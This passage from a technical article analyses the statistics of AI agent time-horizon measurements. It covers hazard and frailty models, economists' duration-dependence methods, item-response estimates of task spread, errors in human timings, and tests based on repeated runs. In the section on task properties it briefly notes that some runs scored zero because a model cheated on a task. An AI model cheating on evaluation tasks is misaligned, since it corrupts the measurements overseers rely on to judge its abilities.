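Zhao proves that even if an analyst could remove all these distortions and learn the pooled curve exactly, its shape would not show whether the hazard falls during a task. The results follow in a few steps from classical theorems, which matters because the preprint discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation. Zhao reports having personally checked the proofs.

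The first result is that mixtures of constant hazards can produce every log-logistic curve with β at or below 1. The proof starts from the exponential e^(−λt), which falls ever more slowly and whose successive derivatives alternate in sign forever. Any average of exponentials has the same property. Bernstein's theorem gives the converse, that any curve that starts at 1 and has this property is an average of exponentials. Zhao checks in two steps that METR's formula has the property. It holds for 1/(1 + u), and it still holds when u is replaced by (t/h)^β, provided that β is at most 1. The same argument covers Weibull curves with κ at or below 1.

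Zhao's second result lets the hazard change inside tasks. Each task's cumulative hazard is Z × (t/s)^k, where Z is the task's frailty, s sets the time scale and k is the within-task shape. The frailties can have any distribution at all, as long as it is the same at every task length. Within this model:

- a log-logistic curve with slope β can come from any within-task shape k ≥ β, and from no smaller one;
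- a Weibull curve with shape κ can come from any within-task shape k ≥ κ, and from no smaller one.

The reason is easiest to see in the rescaled time τ = t^k, in which every task has a constant hazard. METR's curve is still log-logistic in τ, but with slope β/k, so by the first result it is a mixture of constant hazards if β/k is at most 1. If k is below β, no frailty distribution can produce the curve, because the curve would start out flat in τ, which implies that the average frailty is zero and that no task ever fails. The required frailties follow a Mittag-Leffler distribution for the log-logistic curve, with the exponential distribution as a special case, and a positive stable distribution for the Weibull curve.

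For example, three different accounts of what happens during a task produce the curve with β = 0.8 exactly. They differ in how much they require tasks to vary. The last column measures this variation by the length at which the agent would pass a task of a given difficulty half the time.

| Within-task shape k | Hazard during one task | Half-way length, 90th percentile relative to 10th |
|---|---|---|
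| 0.8 | falls 13% with each doubling of time | 47 times |
| 1 | stays constant | 80 times |
| 2 | doubles with each doubling of time | about 190 times |

The more the hazard rises within tasks, the wider the spread between tasks must be to hide the rise. Even the falling hazard in the top row needs a large spread, because a frailty model with a Weibull hazard and no spread gives a Weibull curve, not a log-logistic one.

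The same problem appears in simulated data. Zhao simulated agents whose hazard was constant within each task, with Mittag-Leffler frailties, and fitted a Weibull curve to the pooled results. The fitted κ was 0.53, lower than the real agents' values, which cluster around 0.6. A Weibull fit with κ = 0.6 therefore shows that the within-task shape is at least 0.6, if the model's assumptions hold, but sets no upper limit.

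Zhao also credits two others who had made the point informally. In the October 2026 preprint *Three hazards under one horizon*, Pranay Mahendrakar argues that the constant-hazard, step-by-step and log-logistic accounts describe different levels of the same data, and that analysts should publish each task's success rate over repeated attempts. According to the preprint's subtitle, the 50% trend hardly depends on which account is right, but every forecast at high reliability does. The documentation for Ranadhir Ghosh's HorizonKit, a software package for agent reliability statistics, warns that a better fit cannot distinguish between the explanations, but pooling or replication can.

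### What a slope above 1 excludes

For a log-logistic curve, the 80% horizon is 4^(−1/β) times the 50% horizon. So β is at most 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, which an analyst can check from the two published numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and 50% horizon of 59 minutes give β = 1.01, but the 80% horizon is rounded to the nearest minute, and its unrounded value could put β above or below 1.

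If the ratio is above a quarter, β is above 1 and the curve's hazard rises at the start. No mixture of constant hazards can produce this rise, as the variance formula for mixtures shows. Zhao's results show more generally that, within the frailty model, a log-logistic curve with β above 1 requires the within-task hazard to rise somewhere in the task.

Zhao's estimates include models on both sides of the line. Some models were tested on both Time Horizon 1.0, METR's original suite of 170 tasks, and Time Horizon 1.1.

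| AI | Suite | β | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Within-task shapes that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 1.0 | 1.07 | 0.27 | rising only |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.1 | 0.90 | 0.22 | mildly falling, constant or rising |
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 1.11 | 0.29 | rising only |
| GPT-5 | 1.1 | 0.79 | 0.17 | falling, constant or rising |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.1 | 0.61 | 0.10 | falling, constant or rising |

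Both rows are for GPT-5, but METR changed the task suite between them and reran most of the attempts. The first curve is inconsistent with a constant hazard, and the second is consistent with one. In the old suite, β was above 1 for 15 of the 32 models that Zhao could analyse, compared with 1 of 20 in the new suite. These are point estimates without error bars, and many are close enough to 1 that they could easily fall on the other side of it.

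The exclusion also depends on the log-logistic formula being accurate at very short lengths. With β = 1.11, GPT-5's pooled hazard rises only until its success rate has fallen to 90%, at about 17 minutes, and then declines. The case against a constant hazard therefore depends entirely on the formula's shape for tasks of a few minutes, where Barry found that it describes agents worst. A Weibull curve matched to the same results at the 50% horizon has κ = 0.80 and excludes much less, since either a constant hazard or a mildly falling one could produce it. Held-out prediction could not distinguish the two formulas, so the stronger conclusion depends on the choice of formula.

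Repeated runs of the same task provide information that the pooled curve lacks. Zhao uses them to test whether the hazard rises or falls. The results lean towards a rising hazard for some frontier models, but they depend on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data.

### True and spurious duration dependence

Economists met the same problem in the study of unemployment. People who have been out of work for a year tend to find jobs more slowly than people who have just lost one. Long unemployment may itself damage their prospects, which economists call true duration dependence, or the most employable may leave first, which they call spurious duration dependence. Tony Lancaster's 1979 model allows for both by multiplying three factors: a baseline hazard that changes with time, the effect of observed characteristics such as age, and an unobserved personal factor equivalent to frailty.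 *The Proportional Hazard Model in Economics* (Hausman and Woutersen, 2005), a review, attributes part of the model's popularity to its inclusion of both explanations for a falling hazard.

Lancaster and Stephen Nickell argued in 1980 that analysts could not tell the explanations apart from the data. Elbers and Ridder (1982), in *True and Spurious Duration Dependence*, showed that they can if they also observe variables that affect the hazard. According to Hausman and Woutersen, a single yes-or-no variable is enough, as long as the unobserved factor is unrelated to it. Suppose a training course doubles everyone's chance of finding work in any given week. If people were otherwise alike, the trained group's hazard would stay at twice the untrained group's. If they differ, the trained group loses its most employable members sooner, and the gap between the two hazards narrows. The way it narrows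 is evidence of how much people differ.

In agent data, one candidate for such a variable is the AI itself. Suppose two AIs attempt the same tasks, and one fails at φ times the other's rate on each task. Suppose also that both pooled curves are log-logistic with β = 0.8, and that the horizons are one hour and four hours. In Zhao's frailty model, the ratio of the horizons is φ^(1/k). Because the second AI introduces φ, which nobody observes, a constant hazard (k = 1) with φ = 4 fits the data just as well as a rising hazard (k = 2) with φ = 16.

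Elbers and Ridder's result avoids this trade-off by also requiring the average frailty to be finite. With a log-logistic curve, only k = β meets this condition, because any larger k needs some tasks with hazards so extreme that the average is infinite. For β = 0.8, an analyst who required a finite average would conclude that the hazard falls within tasks.

That conclusion would be fragile, because the condition concerns tasks that an agent fails almost at once, and these affect the curve only at very short lengths. Constant hazards with gamma frailties of variance 2.2, whose average is finite, give a curve with the same 50% and 80% horizons as the log-logistic with β = 0.8. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, this curve predicts 97.4% success on one-minute tasks, against the log-logistic's 96.4%, and 29% on four-hour tasks, against 25%. With about 230 tasks and stray failures on the easy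 ones, METR's data could hardly distinguish a constant hazard from a falling one on that basis. In addition, tasks that are hard for one AI may be easy for another, which would break the assumption of a common φ.

Other economists looked for conditions that need no observed variables. Heckman and Singer (1984), in *The Identifiability of the Proportional Hazard Model*, give such conditions for a large class of baseline hazards with a specified formula. These conditions restrict the distribution of the unobserved factor, which Zhao's model leaves completely free. Ridder and Woutersen (2003), in *The Singularity of the Information Matrix of the Mixed Proportional Hazard Model*, instead require the baseline hazard to be neither zero nor infinite near the start. Among Weibull hazards, only k = 1 meets this requirement, so applying it inside tasks would assume the shape instead of estimating it.

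Hausman and Woutersen write in their review that if an analyst assumes gamma frailty and the true distribution is something else, the estimates of everything in the model can be wrong, however large the sample. They also cite simulations in which real heterogeneity was hard to detect once the baseline hazard could take a flexible shape. If an analyst fitted METR's data with a Weibull hazard and gamma frailty together, the estimate of k would depend largely on the choice of the gamma.

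Ridder and Verbakel, in *On the estimation of the proportional hazards model*, find that leaving out heterogeneity biases the estimated baseline hazard towards a decline, as the variance formula would suggest. Zhao's lower bound on k is a version of this result for agents. Economists have also used several observations of the same person, as Alvarez, Borovičková and Shimer (2015) did with two per person. Repeated runs are the nearest equivalent for agents.

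### Whether a falling hazard is the simpler explanation

None of this is a reason to believe that hazards rise or stay constant. An analyst could accept Zhao's proofs and still hold that a falling hazard is the simplest explanation of a pooled curve with κ below 1. Ord reasoned similarly, taking the simplest survival curve as the default and moving to the next simplest when the evidence seemed to require it. On this view, there is no need to assume an unobserved distribution of frailties.

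Counting parameters doesn't support this. A Weibull curve with no variation between tasks has two parameters, a horizon and a shape. Constant hazards with gamma frailty also have two, an average hazard and a variance. Fixing the variance leaves one parameter, as in Ord's original exponential, and fixing it at 1 gives METR's curve with β = 1. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares a constant-hazard model with METR's logistic on a set of mathematical programming problems, and notes that the logistic is more flexible but needs an extra parameter per model.

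A Weibull curve without variation between tasks also implies that an agent has exactly the same chance of success on every one-hour task, whether the task is a tidy script or an obscure bug. METR's runs contradict this. Nguyen and Fithian observed that an agent's attempts at the same task all pass or all fail much more often than they would if the runs were independent. The model therefore has to include some variation between tasks. The falling hazard is then an additional assumption, and an analyst who makes it has to show that variation alone can't produce the curve.

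That makes a constant hazard a reasonable default, though its simplicity doesn't prove it correct. With constant hazards, a slope of 0.8 requires that, among tasks that take humans equally long, the agent's half-life at the 90th percentile be about 80 times its half-life at the 10th. If the real spread is smaller, something else must be flattening the curve, either a hazard that falls during tasks or one of the distortions at short lengths. If the spread is larger, the hazard must rise during tasks to compensate.

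## Measuring how much tasks of the same length differ

METR's data can be used to estimate how much tasks of the same length really differ, because each agent attempts each task several times and about two dozen agents attempt the same tasks.

### Agreement between runs

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour. If it had a 50% chance on every one-hour task, eight runs at the same task would all pass or all fail less than 1% of the time. If it always passed half of the tasks and always failed the other half, all eight runs would always have the same result. The gamma-frailty example that reproduces METR's curve with β = 1 falls between these cases. At the 50% horizon in that example, tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so eight runs at the same task all pass or all fail 22% of the time.

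Some agreement between runs is expected, because agents usually pass very easy tasks and fail very hard ones. An agent with a 99% chance of passing a task passes all eight runs 92% of the time. To estimate the expected agreement, Nguyen and Fithian fitted METR's logistic curve with one slope for all AIs, took its predicted success rate for each AI on each task, and assumed that runs were independent. They predicted that about 60% of the run sets would be all passes or all failures, but 83% were.

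Some of the extra agreement between runs may come from how they were made. As Zhao notes, runs launched together share infrastructure, and an AI with nearly deterministic output will repeat its mistakes. This matters most to analysts who use agreement between runs to infer whether the hazard rises or falls. Also, when all of an AI's runs on a task fail, the task may be hard for every AI or only for that one. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between AIs' results across tasks, though part of that arises because all AIs do worse on longer tasks.

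### Expressing difficulty as time

Psychologists who design exams use item-response models, which give each student an ability and each question a difficulty, and estimate both from the record of who answered what correctly. Jonas Moss fitted one to the Time Horizon 1.1 data in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026). With p for the chance that an AI passes a task, the model is

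ln(p / (1 − p)) = a × (ability − difficulty)

difficulty = b + c × ln(human time) + u

The discrimination, a, measures how well a task separates strong AIs from weak ones. It is a property of the task, whereas METR's slope is a property of the AI. The number c measures how fast average difficulty grows with length. The residual, u, which has no equivalent in METR's curve, measures how much harder the task is for AIs than an average task of its length.

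Dividing the residual u by c converts it into time. A task that takes a human time t is as hard as an average task of length t × e^(u/c), which Moss calls its equivalent difficulty time. A ten-minute task that AIs find unusually hard might have an equivalent difficulty time of 50 minutes. Moss estimates the standard deviation of u at 1.51, which corresponds to a factor of about 4.7 in length. A task two standard deviations harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task about 23 times longer.

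If the residuals are roughly normal, this implies that the 90th percentile of equivalent difficulty is about 53 times the 10th. For a slope of 0.8, the mixing explanation requires a ratio of 80 if the hazard is constant, or 47 if it falls mildly (k = 0.8). The measured spread is therefore about as large as the explanation requires, but the estimate is far too rough to distinguish 47 from 80.

The estimated spread may be too high because Moss assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, whereas Nguyen and Fithian found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A straight line through the middle of that range would make two-minute tasks look up to four times too hard for their length and half-hour tasks up to four times too easy, and the model would count both errors as spread. The estimate may also be too low, because u is the same for every AI and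 so leaves out whatever makes a task hard for only one of them. The spread for a single agent should therefore be wider.

Nguyen and Fithian address both problems. In their simpler model, a flexible curve (a spline) replaces the straight line, and all the AIs share it. Their item-response model adds three things:

- a family effect, which allows for similar tasks being hard or easy together;
- a residual for each task, whose typical size can change with length;
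- a correlation between runs by the same AI on the same task, which covers difficulty specific to that pair.

The pooled curve is then the average success probability over the family effects and residuals, as in the frailty calculations. Allowing the spread to change with length matters because those calculations assume it is constant.

They tested the models by predicting results on task families left out of the fit. Both models did better than the shared-slope logistic on all 12 measures, although the advantage was small for most individual AIs. It came mostly from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, whose results the flat stretch affects most. For the strongest AIs the three fitted curves nearly coincide, so modelling the spread adds little for an analyst who only wants a recent agent's 50% horizon.

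Human time still predicts difficulty fairly well over the whole suite. Kwa and colleagues found that it explained 83% of the variation in average success rates between tasks in the original suite, but much of this comes from the contrast between tasks that take a few seconds and tasks that take hours. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* (2025), a LessWrong post by the user shash42, removed the single-step questions, and the share dropped to about 51%. Another participant, who had worked on METR's suite, correctly replied that narrowing the range of lengths always lowers this share. But the narrower range is the one that matters for current agents, and human time leaves about half of the variation within it unexplained.

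### Why equally long tasks differ

An agent's time horizon can depend heavily on the subject of the task. METR repeated its method in other domains and found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, while horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. An agent with a one-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of 36 to 90 seconds on tasks that involve clicking through a graphical interface. METR's suite combines software engineering with machine learning and cybersecurity, but it doesn't mix domains as far apart as software and visual computer use.

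Kwa and colleagues also scored the longer tasks on 16 aspects of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes during the task or resources are limited. Among tasks of similar length, AIs did worse on the messier ones.

Human time also depends on who does the task. When METR timed people on issues from its own code repositories, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. The agents' success rates matched the rates predicted from the contractors' times but were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times. Two tasks with the same recorded length could therefore differ in difficulty because the person timed on one knew the subject better.

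*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tests whether measured properties of tasks can account for the spread among tasks of the same length, and reports a mostly negative result. GPT-5.4 graded each of METR's longer tasks on about 25 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent can easily check its score or needs new ideas. The analysis then compared the answers with how far the success rates of four frontier models lay above or below their fitted curves. The only significant result in the expected direction was for tasks solvable entirely by known approaches, and it barely reached significance on one of three metrics. The post lists many possible explanations, including vague definitions and runs that scored zero because the model cheated on a task it might have solved honestly. The negative result is therefore weak evidence that the properties don't matter. For now,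 though, most of the spread has to stay in the statistical model as an unobserved frailty.

### Errors in the human times

Some of the measured spread comes from errors in the recorded task lengths. Barry used the scatter among people's successful attempts at the same task to estimate that 80% of single timings are accurate to within a factor of three. He also compared researchers' guesses of task lengths with the times people later took, and found that 80% of the guesses were within a factor of four.

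In natural logarithms, the error of a single timing has a standard deviation of 0.78, and the error of a guess has one of 1.05. Because variances of independent errors add, we can roughly estimate how much these errors contribute to Moss's figure. Moss's standard deviation, a factor of 4.7, corresponds to a variance of about 2.4. The error variance is 1.1 for a guessed length and 0.3 for the average of two timings. If 29% of tasks have guessed lengths and the rest have two timings each, errors contribute about 0.5 on average, or a little over a fifth of the total. Without them, one standard deviation would be a factor of four instead of 4.7, so most of the spread would remain.

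In a comment on Moss's post, Barry suspected that the guessed lengths had inflated Moss's estimate of the spread, because Moss's model uses one standard deviation for both guessed and timed tasks. Barry's own Bayesian model treated the two groups separately. The breakdown supports his suspicion for the guessed tasks, where errors could account for nearly half of the variance.

Barry also used a method called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation) to estimate how much the errors distort the horizons. Because he couldn't remove the errors, he added more by multiplying each recorded length by random noise. He refitted the curve to 200 of these noisier datasets at each of several noise levels, then fitted a trend to the results. Extending the trend back to no error at all gives the corrected horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction depends on which curve he fits.

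| Curve | Corrected 50% horizon | Change | Corrected 80% horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 7 h 38 min | −36% | 1 h 16 min | +9% |
| Logistic, one slope for all AIs | 7 h 51 min | −6% | 1 h 30 min | −6% |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min | −39% | 1 h 14 min | +9% |

The corrected horizons are closer together than the uncorrected ones, which suggests that the formulas disagreed partly because some are more sensitive than others to errors in length. The size of the correction is very uncertain. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the 95% range of results for Opus 4.6 ran from no change to a 150% increase in the 50% horizon. For frontier models in general, he could not rule out any correction between 0% and 60%.

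As a cruder check, he capped all task lengths at eight hours, which reduced recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. Some horizons still exceeded eight hours, so a few tasks with greatly overestimated lengths can't be the only reason for the long horizons.

### Classical and Berkson error

Whether SIMEX gives the right correction depends on the kind of error. Statisticians distinguish two kinds, here in logarithms of time:

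- with classical error, the recorded length equals the true length plus an error that is unrelated to the true length;
- with Berkson error, the true length equals the recorded length plus an error that is unrelated to the recorded length.

Classical and Berkson errors of the same size can have very different effects. Suppose the true lengths have a median of 30 minutes and a standard deviation of a factor of 7.4, which is plausible for tasks between a minute and 30 hours. If a task has a recorded length of 16 hours and an error as large as in METR's guesses, its true length is typically about seven and a half hours if the error is classical and 16 hours if it is Berkson. The classical figure is lower because 16-hour tasks are rare and shorter ones are common, so a recorded 16 hours is more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate.

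Both kinds of error flatten the pooled curve, but only classical error makes the longest tasks look longer than they are, which raises the 50% horizons of the strongest agents.

METR's data probably contain both classical and Berkson error. Human timings scatter around a task's true length, so their error is classical. Kwa and colleagues rated every RE-Bench task at eight hours, whatever its individual length, which is close to Berkson error. The error in a researcher's guess is Berkson if the researcher sensibly pulls extreme guesses back towards typical values, and classical if the guess is just a noisy reading of the true length.

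Barry's simulation treats all the error as classical. Zhao shows that adding noise moves the results in the same direction under Berkson error, so we can't tell from the SIMEX trend which kind is present. If the error is Berkson, extending the trend backwards corrects too much. In Zhao's example with normally distributed errors, the over-correction was 5.5% for errors as large as those in a single timing and 9.9% for errors as large as those in a guess. The example concerns a quantity computed from pairs of runs, so these percentages don't carry over to horizons, but the over-correction can still occur there. If much of the error in the guesses is Berkson, the 36% reduction for Claude Opus 4.6 is too large.

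The tasks that have both a guess and a timing offer a partial test of whether the error is Berkson or classical. If an analyst regressed the logarithm of the timing on the logarithm of the guess, a slope near 1 would point to Berkson error and a lower slope to classical error. The result might not apply to the tasks with no timing, which are longer on average and which some people tried and failed to finish.

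### When the kind of task changes with length

The kind of task also changes with length in METR's suite, which the frailty formulas don't allow for.

The clearest example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on the original suite, which shash42 examined in *How to game the METR plot*. The model passed nearly 60% of runs on tasks of one to two hours and none on tasks of two to four hours. Only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, and only six of those took more than two. Most of the six were capture-the-flag contests, in which the contestant breaks into a deliberately insecure computer system to find hidden text. shash42 speculates that Anthropic may have avoided training the model in cybersecurity for safety reasons.

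The logistic curve METR fitted to these results fell below the 95% confidence intervals for tasks of half an hour to an hour and for tasks of one to two hours. It gave the model a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, although the model passed more than half its runs on tasks longer than that.

Kwa and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed some tasks of more than four hours. Its success rate fell to zero and then rose again as tasks got longer, so the data can't be a survival curve, which never rises.

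The effect is easy to write down. If the suite contains several kinds of task, each with its own curve, the pooled curve is the sum of share × success over the kinds. Its slope has two parts:

slope of pooled curve = sum of (share × slope of success) + sum of (slope of share × success)

The pooled success rate can fall with length both because the agent does worse on longer tasks of the same kind and because the mix of tasks changes. Suppose an agent passes 60% of ordinary tasks at an hour and a half and 45% at three hours, and never passes a contest. If none of the shorter tasks are contests and two-thirds of the longer ones are, the pooled success rate falls from 60% to 15%. Of that 45-point drop, 15 points come from the extra length and 30 from the contests.

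A few tasks can also push a horizon up. The five RE-Bench tasks mostly ask the agent to improve some measure of performance as much as possible, and Claude Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this. On the four that its predecessor, Opus 4.5, did not already solve every time, success rates rose from 0–50% to 86–100%. When Barry removed all the publicly available tasks, including these five, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry attributes the drop to the large effect a few tasks can have on a horizon.

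METR's error bars capture only part of the uncertainty that comes from differences between tasks. The bootstrap redraws task families from the existing suite, so it reflects the sampling noise from having six tasks of two to four hours instead of sixty. If nearly all the families at some length are of one kind, the same will be true in nearly every redraw, so the error bars won't reflect how results might change with other kinds of tasks.

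Fitting a separate curve to each kind of task would remove the effect, but six tasks between two and four hours are too few for that. The shared spline in Nguyen and Fithian's models accounts for changes in the task mix that affect all AIs alike, such as the flat stretch, but not for a gap in one developer's training. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that difficulty may not rise steadily with human time beyond 30 hours, where new tasks could make the curve unusually flat or steep again.

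## Using repeated runs to test whether the failure rate changes within a task

A pooled curve with β = 0.8 is consistent with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task, provided the tasks vary by the right amount in each case. Each case requires a different amount of variation, so each leads to a different prediction of how often two runs of the same task will have the same result. The more the tasks vary, the more often the two results match, because both runs share the task's frailty.

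### What a second run adds

The measure pass^r is the probability that r separate runs of the same task all succeed. (It is usually written pass^k, but here k is the within-task shape.) τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark for agents that deal with users, introduced it. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue in *Beyond pass@1* that most benchmarks record whether a model succeeds once, whereas people who deploy agents need consistent success.

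*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual estimate of the chance that r runs of one task all pass. It is the share of all groups of r runs in which every run passed. With c passes in n runs, the estimate for pairs is c(c−1)/(n(n−1)). An agent that passed six of its eight runs has 15 all-pass pairs out of 28, or 54%. The estimate assumes that earlier runs leave nothing behind that could affect later ones, such as a half-edited file.

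Squaring the pass rate instead would give 56%. This overestimates on average because it also pairs each run with itself, and the error can be large when r is large. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran recent models 20 times on each of 507 business-workflow tasks. GPT-5.2 passed all 20 runs on 44 tasks, or 8.7%, but the paper's plug-in method, which raises each task's pass rate to the 20th power, gives a pass^20 of 11.75%. Both figures imply that the tasks differ greatly in difficulty for GPT-5.2, which passed 46% of single runs. If it had a 46% chance on every task, it would have passed all 20 runs on about one task in five million. A model's single-run rate also doesn't determine its pass^20. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single runs and second on pass^20.

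The extra information can be written as a variance. Let p be an agent's chance of passing a particular task. The single-run success rate S is the average of p over tasks of a given length, and pass^2 is the average of p². Hence

pass^2 = S² + variance of p between tasks of that length

Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, prove the corresponding inequality for any number of runs. If runs share some hidden condition, pass^r is at least the r-th power of the single-run rate, and the two are equal only if the condition doesn't affect the chance of success. They suggest using the gap between the two as a quick test of whether runs are independent. The hidden condition could be the task's difficulty, but it could also be a common prompt template or the state of a cache. Attributing the whole gap to difficulty therefore assumes that the runs share nothing else that affects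 success.

### Why the second curve is a shifted copy of the first

In Zhao's frailty model, a task with frailty Z has the cumulative hazard Z × H(t), where H(t) = (t/s)^k. One run passes with probability e^(−ZH(t)), and two runs both pass with probability e^(−2ZH(t)). Running a task twice therefore has the same effect as doubling its cumulative hazard. Making the task longer also raises its cumulative hazard, and the length that doubles it is the same multiple of t for every task, whatever its frailty:

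2 × (t/s)^k = (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k

Averaging over the tasks gives

pass^2(t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

If each unit on the horizontal axis is a doubling of human time, the pass^2 curve is the single-run curve shifted 1/k units to the left. For r runs, the shift is log₂(r)/k units. The frailty distribution does not appear in the formula because S already contains its effect.

If the hazard is constant, the chance of at least one failure in two attempts at a one-hour task equals the chance of failure in one attempt at a two-hour task. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so two one-hour attempts carry less risk than one two-hour attempt. For k = 2, their combined risk equals that of a 1.4-hour attempt. If the hazard falls, their combined risk equals that of an attempt longer than two hours.

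The table works this out for METR's curve with β = 0.8, where pass^2 at the 50% horizon is 1/(1 + 2^(0.8/k)).

| What happens within tasks | Shift in doublings (1/k) | Both runs succeed at the 50% horizon | Length at which both succeed half the time, as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard falls mildly (k = 0.8) | 1.25 | 33% | 0.42 |
| Hazard stays constant (k = 1) | 1 | 36% | 0.50 |
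| Hazard rises (k = 2) | 0.5 | 43% | 0.71 |
| All tasks of a length are alike | – | 25% | 0.33 |
| Each task always passes or always fails | 0 | 50% | 1 |

The 25% for identical tasks is only for comparison, because identical tasks with Weibull hazards could not produce a log-logistic curve. Within the model, pass^2 at the 50% horizon is never below a third. Its value under a constant hazard depends on the slope, so 36% is not a general benchmark. For Claude Opus 4.6, whose slope is 0.61, the constant-hazard value is 40%.

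Economists have used repeated observations in a similar way. With one unemployment spell per person, they can separate a changing hazard from differences between people only under assumptions about the unobserved personal factor, such as the finite average that Elbers and Ridder required. *Identification Results for Duration Models with Multiple Spells* (Honoré, 1993) proves that these assumptions are unnecessary when there are several spells per person and the length of one doesn't affect the next. Agent runs seem to meet this last condition, since each run starts afresh.

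Agent data are also less informative than unemployment data. An economist knows how long each spell of unemployment lasted and can compare a person's three-week spell with the same person's thirty-week one. The runs of an agent's task all have the same length, and the analyst learns only whether each passed. So unless we assume the Weibull form, the single-run and pass^2 curves don't always determine the exact shape of the hazard. Zhao constructs an example in which two different hazards produce identical curves, though the hazards differ by only about one part in ten million. Adding the curve for three runs would determine the shape completely.

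### Estimating the shift

Zhao's procedure for one agent has five steps:

1. For each task, compute the agent's pass rate and its share of all-pass pairs.
2. Fit METR's curve to the pass rates. In log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), this is a straight line that falls by 0.69β with each doubling of human time.
3. Fit a line with the same slope to the shares of all-pass pairs, so that only the intercept can change.
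4. Divide the change in the intercept by the slope, which gives the estimate of 1/k.
5. Repeat all this on 1,000 random redraws of the task families, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

For β = 0.8, the line falls by 0.555 per doubling of task length. At the 50% horizon, the log-odds of success in a single run are zero. If both runs succeed 43% of the time there, the log-odds for pairs are −0.277, so 1/k is 0.277/0.555, or 0.5.

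The method is noisy even when all its assumptions hold. Zhao simulated data using two of METR's run schedules, and the estimates of 1/k had a standard deviation of about 0.2. The 95% intervals contained the true value in 88 to 95% of simulations.

Even without the Weibull form, the distance between the pass^2 and single-run curves can show that the average hazard increases. The average hazard up to t is the cumulative hazard divided by t. If this average never increases, doubling a task's length at most doubles its cumulative hazard. A single run then needs a task at least twice as long to match the combined risk of two runs, so the pass^2 curve lies at least one doubling to the left of the single-run curve at every length. If the estimated distance is reliably below one doubling, the average hazard must increase somewhere.

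The inference works in only one direction. The hazard could still fall over part of the task, and a distance above one doubling would not prove that it falls throughout, because the estimate averages over lengths. Step 2 also assumes that the pooled curve is log-logistic. Zhao tried using a curve with no fixed formula instead, but the resulting intervals were too wide to be informative.

### What METR's runs show

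Zhao applied the procedure to METR's public data for Time Horizon 1.0 (170 tasks and 41,629 runs) and Time Horizon 1.1 (228 tasks and 24,008 runs). The paper is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The two suites share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so they are not independent tests of the result.

A falling hazard would make 1/k greater than 1, but no interval for 1/k lies entirely above 1. Zhao checked 626 combinations of AI and analysis that used all pairs of runs, and another 43 that used only runs from different batches or different days. Many of these overlap, so they provide far fewer than 669 separate pieces of evidence. Zhao describes the result as a failure to detect falling hazards, which is weaker than evidence against them.

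The evidence for rising hazards comes from the strongest AIs, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. The older suite has five of them and the newer one has ten. The table gives the number whose whole interval lies below 1, out of those for which Zhao could make an estimate.

| Data used | Older suite (1.0) | Newer suite (1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
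| All tasks weighted equally | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Only tasks of four hours or less | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | – | 0 of 6 |

Runs launched together may share faults, so the comparison between batches is safer. Zhao starts a new batch whenever an hour passes without a new run.

In the newer suite, Claude Opus 4.5 happens to have a slope of 0.80, so the worked example applies to it directly. Its estimated shift is 0.36 doublings, with an interval from 0.21 to 0.56. This corresponds to both runs succeeding about 45% of the time at the 50% horizon, compared with 36% for a constant hazard. Too few of its tasks had runs in different batches for the safer comparison. Three other results, with 95% intervals in brackets, are:

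| AI | Suite | 50% horizon | 1/k, all pairs | 1/k, different batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 121 minutes | 0.270 (0.117–0.478) | 0.304 (0.124–0.535) |
| GPT-5 | 1.1 | 241 minutes | 0.462 (0.265–0.761) | 0.446 (0.226–0.818) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.1 | 664 minutes | 0.533 (0.292–0.927) | 0.570 (0.275–1.052) |

GPT-5's 0.446 corresponds to a k of about 2.2, which means the failure rate rises steeply as a task goes on. If an agent passes a kind of task half the time when it lasts an hour, then with k = 2.2 it would pass the half-hour version 86% of the time and the two-hour version 4% of the time. With a constant failure rate, it would pass them 71% and 25% of the time.

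A rise that steep also requires a spread of about 190-fold between tasks at β = 0.8, far wider than the 53-fold spread implied by Jonas Moss's model. Agreement between an agent's own runs reflects agent-specific difficulty, which Moss's figure leaves out. Both estimates could therefore be right, but only if agent-specific difficulty is nearly as important as shared difficulty.

The evidence from the newer suite is less secure than "9 of 10" makes it sound, because it disappears when the analysis is limited to tasks with measured human times or to tasks with estimated ones. Smaller samples widen the intervals, but the estimates also change. Across the AIs that Zhao could analyse in that suite, the median 1/k is 0.66 with all tasks included (20 AIs), 0.78 with measured times only (20 AIs) and 0.98 with estimated times only (13 AIs). Zhao suggests that errors in the human times or a changing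 mix of tasks could explain this, but has established neither. METR says that the tasks it added for the newer suite probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which could also make the two suites disagree.

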